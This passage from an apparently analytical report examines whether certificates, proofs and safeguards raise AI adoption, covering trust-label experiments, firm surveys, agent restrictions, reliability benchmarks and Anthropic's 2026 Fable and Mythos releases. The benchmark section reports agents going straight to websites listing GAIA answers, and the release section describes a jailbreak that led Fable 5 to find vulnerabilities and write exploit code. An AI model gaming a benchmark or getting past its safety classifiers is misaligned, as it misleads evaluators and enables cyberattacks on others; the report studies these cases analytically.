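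Few customers have the skills to check the proofs, and most would have to rely on Amazon's word or on the few experts who had checked them. Amazon does not report whether anyone chose Cedar because of the proofs. Customers might just as well have chosen it because it was free or because their other software already ran on Amazon's computers.

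## Experiments on whether certificates and proofs change what users do

Researchers can come close to the comparison the price test requires by running experiments in which they tell only some people about a certificate or a proof, whereas Amazon's sales of Cedar cannot show whether customers value a proof.

A certificate is a signal of reliability that people get before they use a system. They experience the reliability itself when they use the system and run into fewer errors. Research can change either without the other. For example, a better training method might halve the errors of a system that has no certificate, and a system can be certified without being improved. So even if a certificate has no effect on what users do in an experiment, reducing errors might still have a large effect.

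### A robo-adviser with a mathematical proof

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000. An adviser at an online bank could invest any part of it, and the rest would stay in an account and lose value to inflation. Each participant got one of four advisers at random. Three were versions of an AI called FinBot. The first came with no information about testing, the second had a certificate from TÜV, a German agency best known for inspecting cars, and the third had a formal proof that it worked correctly. The fourth adviser was a bank employee with a professional certificate.

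The certificate covered standards and procedures and came with a warning that it did not ensure correct results, while the proof covered the results themselves. Such a proof might show that the AI never recommends a risky portfolio to a customer who wants to avoid risk, whatever else that customer enters. Tausch and colleagues therefore expected trust and investment to be lowest for the untested version and highest for the proven one.

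| Adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment | Share investing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no information | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 | 5.4% |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 | 6.2% |
| AI, formally verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 | 7.5% |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 | 3.1% |

Neither the certificate nor the proof raised trust, and ratings of mistrust and dependability hardly differed between the three versions of the AI. Participants felt they had a clearer idea of how the verified AI worked, but the study explained formal verification only briefly, so they may have overestimated how much they understood.

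The median investment was €15,000 higher with the proof than without it, but the differences between the AI versions were not statistically significant. The median also exaggerates the gap, because people favoured round sums such as €50,000 and €80,000, and a few different choices can shift the median substantially. The means differ by only about €4,300.

However, the study was too small to rule out a useful effect. Investments varied so much between people that the 95% confidence interval for the proof's effect on the average investment runs from about €3,200 less to €11,900 more, which would be a rise of nearly a quarter.

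Participants reacted far more strongly to the adviser's results. At the end, the researchers told half of them that the adviser had gained 10% a year over five years, which would have turned €60,000 into about €97,000. They told the other half that it had lost 3% a year, which would have left about €52,000. People who heard about a gain rated the adviser's dependability at 4.91 out of 7, compared with 3.42 for those who heard about a loss. The gap in trust was also large.

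But five-year returns depend heavily on the market, and the text listed market conditions among the reasons for the result. Participants gave great weight to weak evidence about the adviser and almost none to the proof. The comparison suggests that experience matters more than signals, though it covers how people felt about the adviser, not how much more they would invest. No real money was at stake in any part of the study.

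### When a seal makes a difference

*In seal we trust?*, an earlier experiment by Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), also found little effect. Seals on AI systems generally left users' trust unchanged. Trust in the AI did rise among participants who trusted the institution behind the seal, but this may partly be because some people trust most things. Participants wanted verification the most, even though they understood seals for it the least. They may have wanted a system that works, which the word "verification" suggests, without being able to tell whether a given seal ensured it.

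Research on websites offers one explanation for such results. In *Stumbling over the Trust Tipping Point*, Adam, Niehage and colleagues (2020) ran an online experiment with 240 people and found that a seal made a website seem more trustworthy only if it had seemed fairly untrustworthy without one. Above a "tipping point" of trust, the seal had no effect. That makes sense if people only want enough trust to go ahead, since a seal would then make little difference to a shopper already willing to buy from a well-known shop.

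In a later study, *The Contingent Effects of IS Certifications on the Trustworthiness of Websites*, Adam, Lins and colleagues (2024) followed an online experiment with a field experiment on 306 people. They found that a certificate did not make people more likely to register with a website that was already above the tipping point. The field experiment is valuable because it measured real behaviour rather than ratings, but its sample is small. If 10% of visitors normally registered and half the sample saw the certificate, the experiment would usually miss a rise to 15%.

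The tipping point is also too flexible an explanation. Nobody knows in advance where it lies for a new product, so a researcher can explain almost any label's failure by saying that people already trusted the system enough. FinBot scored 3.16 out of 5 for trust without a label, and it is hard to say whether that is above or below the tipping point. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) describes the theory differently, with labels working best on moderately trustworthy systems and less well at both extremes.

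Studies of seals on shopping sites have also found mixed results. Fischer and colleagues cite one research group that found no effect on trust, then found a strong effect years later. In *The influence of trust building user interface elements of web shops*, an experiment with a fictional shop, seals raised trust, while customer reviews and contact details had no significant effect. Shoppers can also misread a seal. Tausch and colleagues describe research from 1999 in which a seal for a shop's business and security practices led people to expect better products.

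Some experiments have found benefits from AI labels. In *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, Scharowski and colleagues (2023) found that labels increased trust and people's stated willingness to use AI, especially when the stakes were high. In interviews, however, a label could more easily address people's worries about privacy than their worries about the AI's performance. That is a limitation for reliability research, which tries to certify performance.

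*Beyond Black Boxes* (2026) reports three studies in which a simple certification label raised trust in an AI system and the intention to use it. After seeing labelled systems, people were also less willing to use systems without a label. If that carries over to real markets, certified products would gain some of their customers from uncertified ones, and total use would rise by less than the experiments suggest. It might even fall if most products had no label. These studies also probably overstate the effect on use because participants can state an intention without acting on it.

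In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The word did not significantly change how people judged three specific situations. But "trustworthy" made the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent, which has little to do with how often it fails.

Labels can also change opinions more than behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people were shown a sycophantic AI, meaning one that tends to tell users what they want to hear. A warning about this lowered people's trust in the AI and their stated likelihood of returning to it, each by less than a fifth of a standard deviation, but had little effect on how far the AI's advice swayed them. Tausch and colleagues speculate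 that a seal may do the reverse, changing behaviour unconsciously without affecting trust, but the difference in investment they found could be due to chance.

### Choices with money at stake

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, paid 330 people about 10 cents for each correct decision. Over 30 rounds, participants judged loan applications, hotel reviews that might be fake, and photographs of skin that might show signs of cancer. In each round they could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, which economists call lemons after the slang for a faulty used car, 15% of the time. The researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own.

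Some participants saw a label with each system's accuracy in tests. All the good systems had a high score, but so did a third of the lemons, much as a real system can do well on a benchmark and badly in use. When six of the ten systems were lemons, a system chosen blindly would be right

0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 15% = 45%

of the time, so people would do better alone. Six systems had a high score, and four of those were good. One chosen at random from these six would be right 65% of the time, so a participant who worked out the odds should have started to delegate.

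People who saw the labels, which gave partial information, delegated about as often as people who did not. But they chose better systems when they delegated, and got about 0.8 more answers right out of every ten. With only three lemons in the pool, the gain was 1.2 answers out of ten, again without a significant change in how often people delegated. In Gans's model, too, better information can improve people's choice of when to rely on AI without raising total use.

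People did delegate more when they had complete information. Thirty participants faced nine lemons and one good system, with enough information to identify the good one with certainty, and they delegated 58% of their decisions. Groups that faced nine lemons with less information delegated only about a third of theirs, mostly to lemons. This is the best evidence in these experiments that assurance can increase adoption, although the group was small and real assurance is never so complete.

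Even so, these participants made about four in ten decisions themselves, although the AI would have been right far more often. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust may explain this. A certificate might reduce distrust, but it would do little to change the behavior of someone who simply prefers to decide.

Experience did little to make up for missing information in this market. Participants learned after every decision whether it had been right, but those without labels barely improved their estimates of how many systems were lemons. They overestimated the number when lemons were rare and underestimated it when lemons were common. The set of systems also changed after each round, so participants couldn't find a good one and stay with it.

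People learn more easily when they deal with a single tool. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants watched an AI tool try to draw diagrams and then bid for the chance to use it on a task with a cash reward. Those who had seen it make one error bid 27 cents on average, compared with 24 cents after three errors and 21 cents after five. Whether the errors came on easy or hard diagrams changed bids by only a cent or two. People valued the tool more when they saw fewer errors, even without a label. The results also suggest that people count errors but pay little attention to where they occur, which is a problem if a tool is excellent at one kind of work and bad at another.

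An experiment that varies both the certificate and the AI's actual error rate can separate the effect of the certificate from the effect of using the AI. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a consulting firm's summary of one such study, describes 644 people who used an AI to identify bacterial infestations. Before they used it, a certificate raised average trust from 3.19 to 3.53. Afterwards, trust depended mainly on how reliable the AI had been. Poor performance also disappointed people more when the system was certified, and this lowered their trust. If the summary is accurate, a certificate may help persuade people to try a system but cannot keep them using one that disappoints them. Tausch and colleagues had expected a similar backlash against their certified and verified advisers after a loss, but found no clear sign of one.

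Users can learn how reliable an AI system is from experience only if its errors are common enough to notice. Someone who uses a system 50 times has a 61% chance of seeing no failures if it fails once in 100 uses, and a 95% chance if it fails once in 1,000. Most such users would see no failures from either system, even though one fails ten times as often as the other. Individuals therefore have to rely on signals to judge the risk of rare failures, which are often the ones that matter most. These experiments suggest that they use such signals badly.

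### Firms as buyers

A bank that buys a robo-adviser decides very differently from a person with an imaginary inheritance. Its purchasing department might reject any product without a recognised certificate. Its lawyers might want proof of testing in case a customer sues, and its insurer might charge more without it, much as American fire insurers made approved wiring a condition of cheaper cover. All the bank's customers would then see a certified adviser, and an experiment on them could find that the certificate had no effect, even though the bank would not have offered the product without it.

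Lins, Löbbers and colleagues asked three panels, 60 experts in all, why online vendors buy seals and how consumers see them. The answers did not match, and some vendors were buying seals to influence people other than consumers. Tausch and colleagues suggest that professional buyers, who have the time and skill to understand a proof, may respond to it more than the public does.

Fischer and colleagues came closer to studying such buyers by interviewing 16 people, most of whom had built or trained AI models. The participants saw labels that graded a model's accuracy and energy use, modeled on household appliance labels. Many liked the labels, and one compared the experience to shopping for a washing machine. Their trust depended most on how usable a label was and who had issued it, but they disagreed about whether developers should certify themselves. People who volunteer for a study of labels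 are likely to be interested in them already, and the participants did not have to buy anything.

The experiments on individuals could also overstate the effect on firms. A bank can run a pilot with 10,000 old cases and count the errors itself. It would find about 100 with the system that fails once in 100 uses and about 10 with the one that fails once in 1,000, so an outside certificate might add little. This works only if the bank can recognise the errors. When mistakes take years to come to light, the bank can't judge a system's reliability much better than its customers can.

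A choice experiment with purchasing managers would be more informative. Each manager would see pairs of AI products that differ in price, error rate and whether they have been independently tested, and would choose one from each pair. If managers were equally likely to pick a tested product at €110,000 and an otherwise identical untested one at €100,000, the testing would be worth €10,000 to them. Their choices would still be hypothetical, and they would make them alone, without having to persuade the legal department as they might in a real purchase.

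An even better experiment would have an AI vendor send an independent test report to a random half of its prospective clients, then record who signs a contract and how much work they hand over a year later. But it would not measure the effect of an insurer beginning to require such reports from every client, because there would be no clients without the requirement to compare them with.

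## What firms report and what deployed AI agents show

Without such an experiment, the best evidence on firms comes from asking them about AI and looking at what they let it do. Both suggest that doubts about reliability limit how much work firms hand over to AI more than they stop firms from using it at all.

### Why some firms do not use AI

From November 2025 to February 2026, the US Census Bureau added questions about AI to its business survey. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports the answers from that state. Among firms that did not plan to use AI, the most common reason was that it was "not applicable" to their business, followed by a lack of knowledge about what AI can do.

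More firms cite lack of need or lack of skill than unreliability as a reason for not using AI, but "not applicable" can cover several reasons. A roofer with four employees who has nothing for AI to do could give that answer, and so could one who tried a chatbot, got a badly wrong estimate for materials and decided that AI was no use for roofing. The question also went only to firms with no plans to use AI. The retailer whose clerk approves every refund already uses AI, so nobody would have asked why it needs the clerk.

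Firms across the United States have adopted AI slightly faster than they expected. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found that between 17% and 20% of businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, and that between 20% and 23% expected to use it within six months. By November, 25% were using it.

Much of this use is shallow. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed the added questions for the whole country and found that 66% of firms with AI used it only to help people with their tasks. Of the firms that had replaced tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a small number. Firms used AI most in sales and marketing. Production, distribution and sourcing were among the areas where they used it least. Reliability could explain this pattern, because a manager can judge a slogan at a glance, whereas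 a mistaken order for parts might stop a factory. Another possible explanation is that language models are built for text. About 117,000 businesses answered these questions, only around a tenth of those asked.

In the European poll of smaller firms, distrust came up about as often as cost, legal uncertainty and lack of expertise. That poll asked about trusting AI with decisions about staff, which may be why reliability features more prominently than in the American answers. Rabanser and colleagues also cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 individuals around the world, whose most common concern about AI was unreliability, including the work of checking its answers. But many people use a tool every day despite worrying about it, so these concerns do not necessarily prevent adoption.

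### Less trust and more spending

In July and August 2026, the technology publication VentureBeat asked whether organisations let AI agents make some changes to live systems based on automated checks alone, or were building towards it. According to Plumb, the share that did or were building towards it fell from 75% to 56% among respondents whose organisations used autonomous agents. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

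The 56% in August combines the 32% of firms that already allowed such changes, for specific low-risk agents or changes, with the 24% that were working towards it. The 19-point fall could therefore have come entirely from firms dropping their plans, without any agent losing an existing permission.

The two surveys also reached different people. August's had 140 respondents, all self-selected, about 118 of them at organisations with autonomous agents. More of them had the final say over AI purchases than in July, but that does not explain the fall, because the share also dropped from 88% to 61% among those decision-makers. Use of OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month. Firms rarely adopt software that fast, so it seems more likely that the two samples differed in some other way, which makes the fall in trust less certain too.

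If the fall is real, bad experiences with testing may be part of the reason. Among respondents whose organisations test AI before deployment, 61% reported that at least one system had passed its tests and then failed in front of customers in the previous year. Even a low failure rate per feature could produce that figure. If a firm releases ten AI features a year and each has a 9% chance of passing its tests and then failing, the firm has a 61% chance of at least one such failure (1 − 0.91¹⁰). Tests that are right nine times in ten are useful, but few firms would let them replace a person when a failure is expensive. When asked which spending on reliability would grow most, 30% of respondents chose human review, 26% monitoring of live systems and 21% automated evaluation.

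Distrust has not stopped firms from spending on AI. *Companies Are Investing in AI, Despite Trusting It Less* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey of IT professionals by Riverbed, which sells IT monitoring software. Of those surveyed, 63% reported higher spending on AI even though hesitation had risen by 4 points, and 91% said that returns had met or exceeded their goals. Every respondent considered AI agents important, so the survey probably reached few sceptics.

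Firms can invest more in AI while trusting it less. A firm that uses AI more will see more of its mistakes, and some of the extra money may pay for people and software to catch them. The survey is evidence against the idea that distrust is holding back AI budgets, but it does not show how much the respondents let AI do on its own.

### How firms restrict their agents

*Measuring Agents in Production* describes in more detail what firms do when they cannot fully trust an agent. Between April and November 2025, its researchers interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, of whom 86 had an agent in production or in a pilot.

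Its best-known percentages come from fewer people than that, because respondents could skip questions. Of the 60 who reported how many steps their agents take alone, 68% gave a figure of at most ten and 47% gave one below five. Only 31 answered the question about evaluation, and 23 of them (74%) had humans check the output. The paper's abstract describes agents as depending "primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents could tick several methods, and 52% had another language model judge the output. The 31 were not a random sample of practitioners, and even if they had been, the true share who use human checks could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%.

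Practitioners' top challenge was "core technical performance", which 38% ranked first. This category includes reliability, robustness and the ability to handle more users. Another 17% ranked compliance first, and 3% ranked governance first.

The interviews are more informative than the percentages because they show how teams use unreliable agents. One agent that investigates faults in live systems has read-only access, so it writes a report and an engineer makes the repair. Others work in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, and their changes go live only after passing fixed checks. In 16 of the 20 cases, people had laid out the steps in order beforehand. For example, an agent that helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks.

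Such restrictions can replace assurance. A firm that does not know whether an agent would ever delete a database can deny it permission to do so, which costs far less than finding out. *Measuring Agents in Production* concludes that teams deliberately give up some capability for control.

Suppose a job takes a person an hour, and an agent can do it in 40 steps. If someone has to spend six minutes on approval after every ten steps, the firm uses 24 minutes of staff time and saves 36 minutes. With a single six-minute approval at the end, it would save 54 minutes. Evidence that justified removing the first three approvals would therefore raise the saving by half without changing the number of firms using AI.

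The interviews also show that repeating tests after an upgrade is a burden. A newer model can break an agent built around an older one, so one team kept old models running alongside new ones.

The study covers agents that firms deployed or piloted, so it provides little evidence about firms that decided to wait. It also reflects conditions in 2025, when the interviewed teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. A limit of ten steps may have been sensible with those models but too low now, unless the agents' reliability has improved less than their abilities.

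### Reliability against accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues set out to measure this. Their twelve metrics break each of the four dimensions of reliability into more specific questions.

| Dimension | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order, and cost similar amounts of time and money |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy holds up when tools fail, when data formats change, and when someone rewords the request |
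| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its success rate, whether it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails, and a score combining both |
| Safety | How often the agent keeps to all the rules, and how serious the breaches are when it does not |

The overall reliability score averages the first three dimensions. Safety stays separate because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would still have a good average.

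The researchers used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because others had found mistakes in the remaining 24. Each agent attempted every task five times. It also received five rewordings of each request, and in some runs the researchers made its tools fail.

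Even careful tests can let agents look up the answers. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the study's results, agents often went straight to websites that listed the answers to GAIA. The researchers blocked those sites for the final version. They also corrected an error in the consistency formula that had given a score of zero to any task with mixed results.

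In the corrected results, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% across the 15 agents, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. These ranges exaggerate the contrast, because weak agents still score fairly high on reliability. An agent that always fails a task gets full marks for consistency of outcome, and even the weakest agents score at least 0.84 for robustness. It is fairer to compare how far each score falls short of perfect. Between the least and the most accurate agent, the error rate falls by 76%, from 83.3% to 20.0%, while the gap between the reliability score and a perfect 1 falls by 52%, from 0.31 to 0.15. Reliability still lags on this measure, but by less.

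However, part of the improvement in reliability is really an improvement in accuracy. About three quarters of the difference between the highest and lowest reliability scores comes from predictability, which the study measures with the Brier score. For each task, this takes the difference between the agent's confidence (from 0 to 1) and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure) and squares it. The average of these squares, subtracted from 1, is the score. Consider an agent that says it is 90% confident whatever the task. If it is right 20% of the time, its score is

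1 − (0.2 × 0.1² + 0.8 × 0.9²) = 0.35

If the agent's accuracy rises to 80%, the score rises to 0.83, even though the agent is no better at predicting which tasks it will fail.

A metric called discrimination is less vulnerable to this problem. It is the chance that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. The most accurate agent scores 0.54, and the best score is 0.75. The most accurate agent's confidence would therefore barely help the retailer choose which one refund in ten to send to the clerk. Some teams in *Measuring Agents in Production* choose which answers to send to experts in a similar way, using the confidence scores of a separate model that judges each answer. They also check a random sample of the answers they don't send, which gives them some protection if the scores are poor.

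Consistency has hardly improved with accuracy. One agent gets 27.6% of tasks right and scores 0.76 for consistency, while another gets 80.0% right and scores 0.77. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task and does not always use the same one.

The newest models in the study, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, are no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA and only slightly more reliable on τ-bench. Princeton University's *Agent*, a page of results for GPT-5.5, lists reliability scores of 0.79 on one benchmark and 0.89 on the other. Developers have since released more capable models, and two benchmarks cover very little of the work that firms give to agents. The most recent models break fewer rules, but wrong charges and refunds are the most common breaches that remain, so the retailer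 has some reason to keep the clerk.

In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan give three ways they might be wrong. First, their choice of metrics is partly subjective. Second, accuracy may become so high that nobody minds how the remaining failures are distributed, although they think unsupervised high-stakes work would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. Third, reliability may be improving quickly in absolute terms even if accuracy is improving faster. A straight-line projection of the trend at the time would have reached perfect reliability in three years, but they doubt the trend will continue because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

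They also suggest that the gap between capability and reliability could help explain why agents have affected the economy only gradually. The study has no data on adoption, so it cannot test this. A future study could do so by tracking how much unsupervised work firms give to agents with similar accuracy but different reliability.

### Who reviews the code

The effect of unsupervised work, or the lack of it, is easiest to measure in software. AI agents now write code far faster than people can read it, and on many projects a person still has to approve each change. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect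 of adopting autocomplete, then agents that work alongside the developer, and then agents that work alone.

| Stage of production | Output relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

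Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to the human work that each stage still requires, such as reviewing a change or preparing a release. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with effort at that stage. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the two, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. Because this is well below 1, the two are strong complements, and plenty of code cannot make up for a shortage of reviewers.

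With that elasticity, if AI multiplies the output of one stage by *A* and human effort at the next stage stays the same, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

(*θ* × *A*⁻³ + 1 − *θ*)^(−1/3)

where *θ* is the percentage rise in the next stage's output when the earlier stage's output rises by 1%. Suppose *θ* is 0.5. Twice as much code then raises the next stage's output by 21%, ten times as much raises it by 26%, and any further increase adds almost nothing. In this model, better code-writing AI makes an hour of review more valuable. This is what the growth test requires, provided that assurance research can make that hour more productive.

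But the researchers inferred the shortage of human effort from the shrinking gains and did not observe people waiting for reviews. Releases might also lag because developers put more improvements into each one or run out of ideas, or because users already have enough software. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps rose overall across four large marketplaces for apps and other software, but total use in the first three months after launch did not rise in any of them. If users do not want more apps, faster review will not increase use.

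The study was also observational. Developers may adopt a new tool just as they start an ambitious project, which would make the tool look more powerful than it is. The study matched developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, and used tests on non-AI tools as another check. The main data come from public projects and leave out most software that companies write for themselves, where rules about review may be stricter.

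*Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) collects more direct evidence about review. At Google, programmers spend an average of about an hour of active work on each change between sending it for review and finally submitting it. A programmer who submits four changes a week would spend about four hours on this, and 2.5 times as many changes would take about ten hours, not counting the reviewers' time. Google has started to use AI to suggest some of the edits that reviewers ask for, which should reduce the total.

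Bhati describes a set of 6,000 real sessions with coding agents in which only 44% of the code the agents wrote survived into users' commits. The agents' code had more security vulnerabilities than code written by people, so some of the lost code deserved to be rejected. Review is working as it should when it rejects a bad change, even though fewer changes then reach the next stage. Assurance research could help by getting good changes approved sooner or by preventing bad ones, but only the first would necessarily raise the number of changes that get through.

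More automatic testing does not always help. Bhati cites a study in which prompting agents to write more or fewer tests had no significant effect on whether they solved the task. Meta had better results with a system that writes tests and then filters them. In one evaluation, 75% of the generated tests could be built, 57% passed reliably, and 25% covered code that no existing test had covered. In later trials, engineers accepted 73% of the tests the system recommended. The filter did checks that a reviewer would otherwise have had to do, and it did not rely on the AI's own opinion of its work.

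### Where checking is cheap

If human review limits what firms can do with AI, agents should get more freedom where a computer can judge the result. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), for example, describes how one engineer supervised Claude as it moved Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. Claude converted about 535,000 lines in 11 days. Nobody can carefully read roughly 49,000 lines of code a day, but a rewritten program should behave like the original, so a computer can run both and compare the results.

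Hobbyists have used AI for a similar job on old video games. They reconstruct source code that would produce the finished game, which used to take teams of volunteers years. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that the work suits AI agents because software can check the result against the original game. The agent quickly finds out when a guess is wrong and tries again.

The check can be even stronger in mathematics. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, 2026) presented a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, an open problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's models found the proof on 18 October 2026, and by the next day it was in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A mathematician who distrusts AI can still accept the result after confirming that the statement in Lean matches the conjecture.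 Without Lean, experts might have needed months to check the proof.

*Measuring Agents in Production* calls coding agents a rare case because compilers and tests give them quick feedback. The study's insurance agent lacks such feedback. Its developers learn of a mistake when an insurer delays approval or someone loses money, so people have to review its work before it goes out. Only one of the study's 20 teams let an agent explore freely, and that agent worked in a sandbox with rigorous automatic tests.

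These examples fit the idea that easier checking leads people to give AI more work, but they are successes that people chose to publicise, and there is no count of similar projects that failed. Easy checks can also miss errors, because a comparison with the old program cannot show whether the old program was right, and tests cover only the cases that someone thought to include.

A larger difficulty is that the price test requires capability to be held fixed, and this comparison does not do that. Models are probably better at rewriting programs and proving theorems than at preparing insurance requests, because developers can train them more easily on tasks that a computer can mark. Firms may give agents more freedom with code because it is easy to check, because the agents make fewer mistakes with it, or both.

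To separate the two, researchers could give many engineers the same model and the same program to rewrite, and give a randomly chosen half a thorough set of tests. They would record how much of the code each engineer accepted without reading it, and how many faults appeared later. Since every engineer would have the same model, any difference between the groups in how much they delegated would have to come from the tests.

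## Releases that depended on safeguards: frontier models and driverless cars

In 2026 Anthropic ran something close to this experiment when it released one model in two versions, with strong safeguards for the public and weaker ones for approved customers. Anthropic chose who got which version, so the assignment was not random, but both versions have the same underlying capability. In a rougher comparison, two driverless car companies received the same permission in the same city, and one lost it ten weeks later.

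### One model with two sets of safeguards

In April 2026 Anthropic released its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to only a few organisations because it feared that the model could be used for cyberattacks. They included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026), and were to test the model against their own products. Anthropic hoped to offer similar abilities to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse.

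Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Its main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests. When a request seems to involve hacking, biology, chemistry or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a rival system, an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The same day, Anthropic gave its existing partners Mythos 5, the same model without the safeguards against hacking.

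| Release in 2026 | Safeguards | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | Too weak for general release, in Anthropic's judgement | Selected organisations |
| Fable 5 (June) | A weaker model answers risky requests | Everyone |
| Mythos 5 (June) | No blocks on hacking requests | Selected organisations |
| Fable 5.2 (November) | Weaker models answer risky requests | Everyone |
| Mythos 5.2 (November) | Looser, for approved work | Organisations that apply and qualify |

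Capability changed little between April and June. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. But the price fell by more than half, which suggests that the model had become cheaper to run, so a shortage of computing power may explain part of the restriction in April. Comparing the two June versions avoids this problem because they were the same model at the same price, and the one with fewer safeguards stayed restricted. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explained that the company can offer Fable to all users because of its safeguards.

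This is the closest any real release comes to the price test, but it shows only what the seller was willing to supply. Anthropic decided who could have the model, and nothing in the sequence shows that customers wanted Fable more because it had classifiers.

The classifiers also don't provide most of the assurance that a business needs. They can stop a criminal from using Fable to break into a retailer's computers, but they don't make Fable any less likely to refund the wrong customer. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5 misbehaved about as rarely as Opus 4.8. The retailer still needs its clerk, even though the classifiers made it possible to buy Fable.

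Safeguards also make the product worse for some users. At launch, Fable passed most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker model, including harmless ones. Suppose a million requests include 100 dangerous ones, and a classifier catches 99 of them but also flags 2% of the rest. About 20,000 harmless requests then get a weaker answer. If research halved the false alarms without letting through more dangerous requests, the full model would answer about 10,000 of those harmless ones. Anthropic later changed Fable 5's biology safeguards to reduce false alarms substantially, and by November the safeguards seem to have reduced performance only slightly in at least some scientific work. On one benchmark of research tasks, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a score of 74.6% with the safeguards on, against 75.3% for Mythos 5.2.

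Anthropic also began to keep customers' data for 30 days to study attacks, and it acknowledged that this policy caused real problems with customers. It now plans a monitoring system that leaves the data on the customer's own computers. The planned system is co-invention in a fairly strict sense, because it adapts an existing safeguard for firms that could not otherwise accept it.

### The withdrawal in June

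Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so on 12 June it shut off both models for everyone, and Fable 5 did not return until 1 July. The June figures therefore reflect this interruption as well as any effect of the general release on adoption.

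The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the method led Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the method more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms in ordinary programming. Government researchers tested the safeguards, and the controls ended.

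This case is weaker evidence than a second experiment would be, because the repair to the safeguards may not be the only reason access resumed. Access stopped when someone found a hole in the safeguards and resumed when Anthropic repaired it, all with the same model. But the government let some American organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June, four days before it lifted the controls on Fable. Mythos 5 has no blocks on hacking requests, so the new classifier cannot have been the reason for that decision. Officials may have been reassured by who the customers were. Anthropic also promised the government more access to future models before release, which may have mattered as much as the repair.

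The episode also shows that safeguards lead to a release only if regulators set a standard that developers can meet. Before the launch, outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour, without finding one. The UK AI Security Institute had made some progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrower jailbreaks, so a rule against any jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it is right, a developer facing such a rule would have little reason to pay for better classifiers, because no improvement would be enough.

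### Launches that waited

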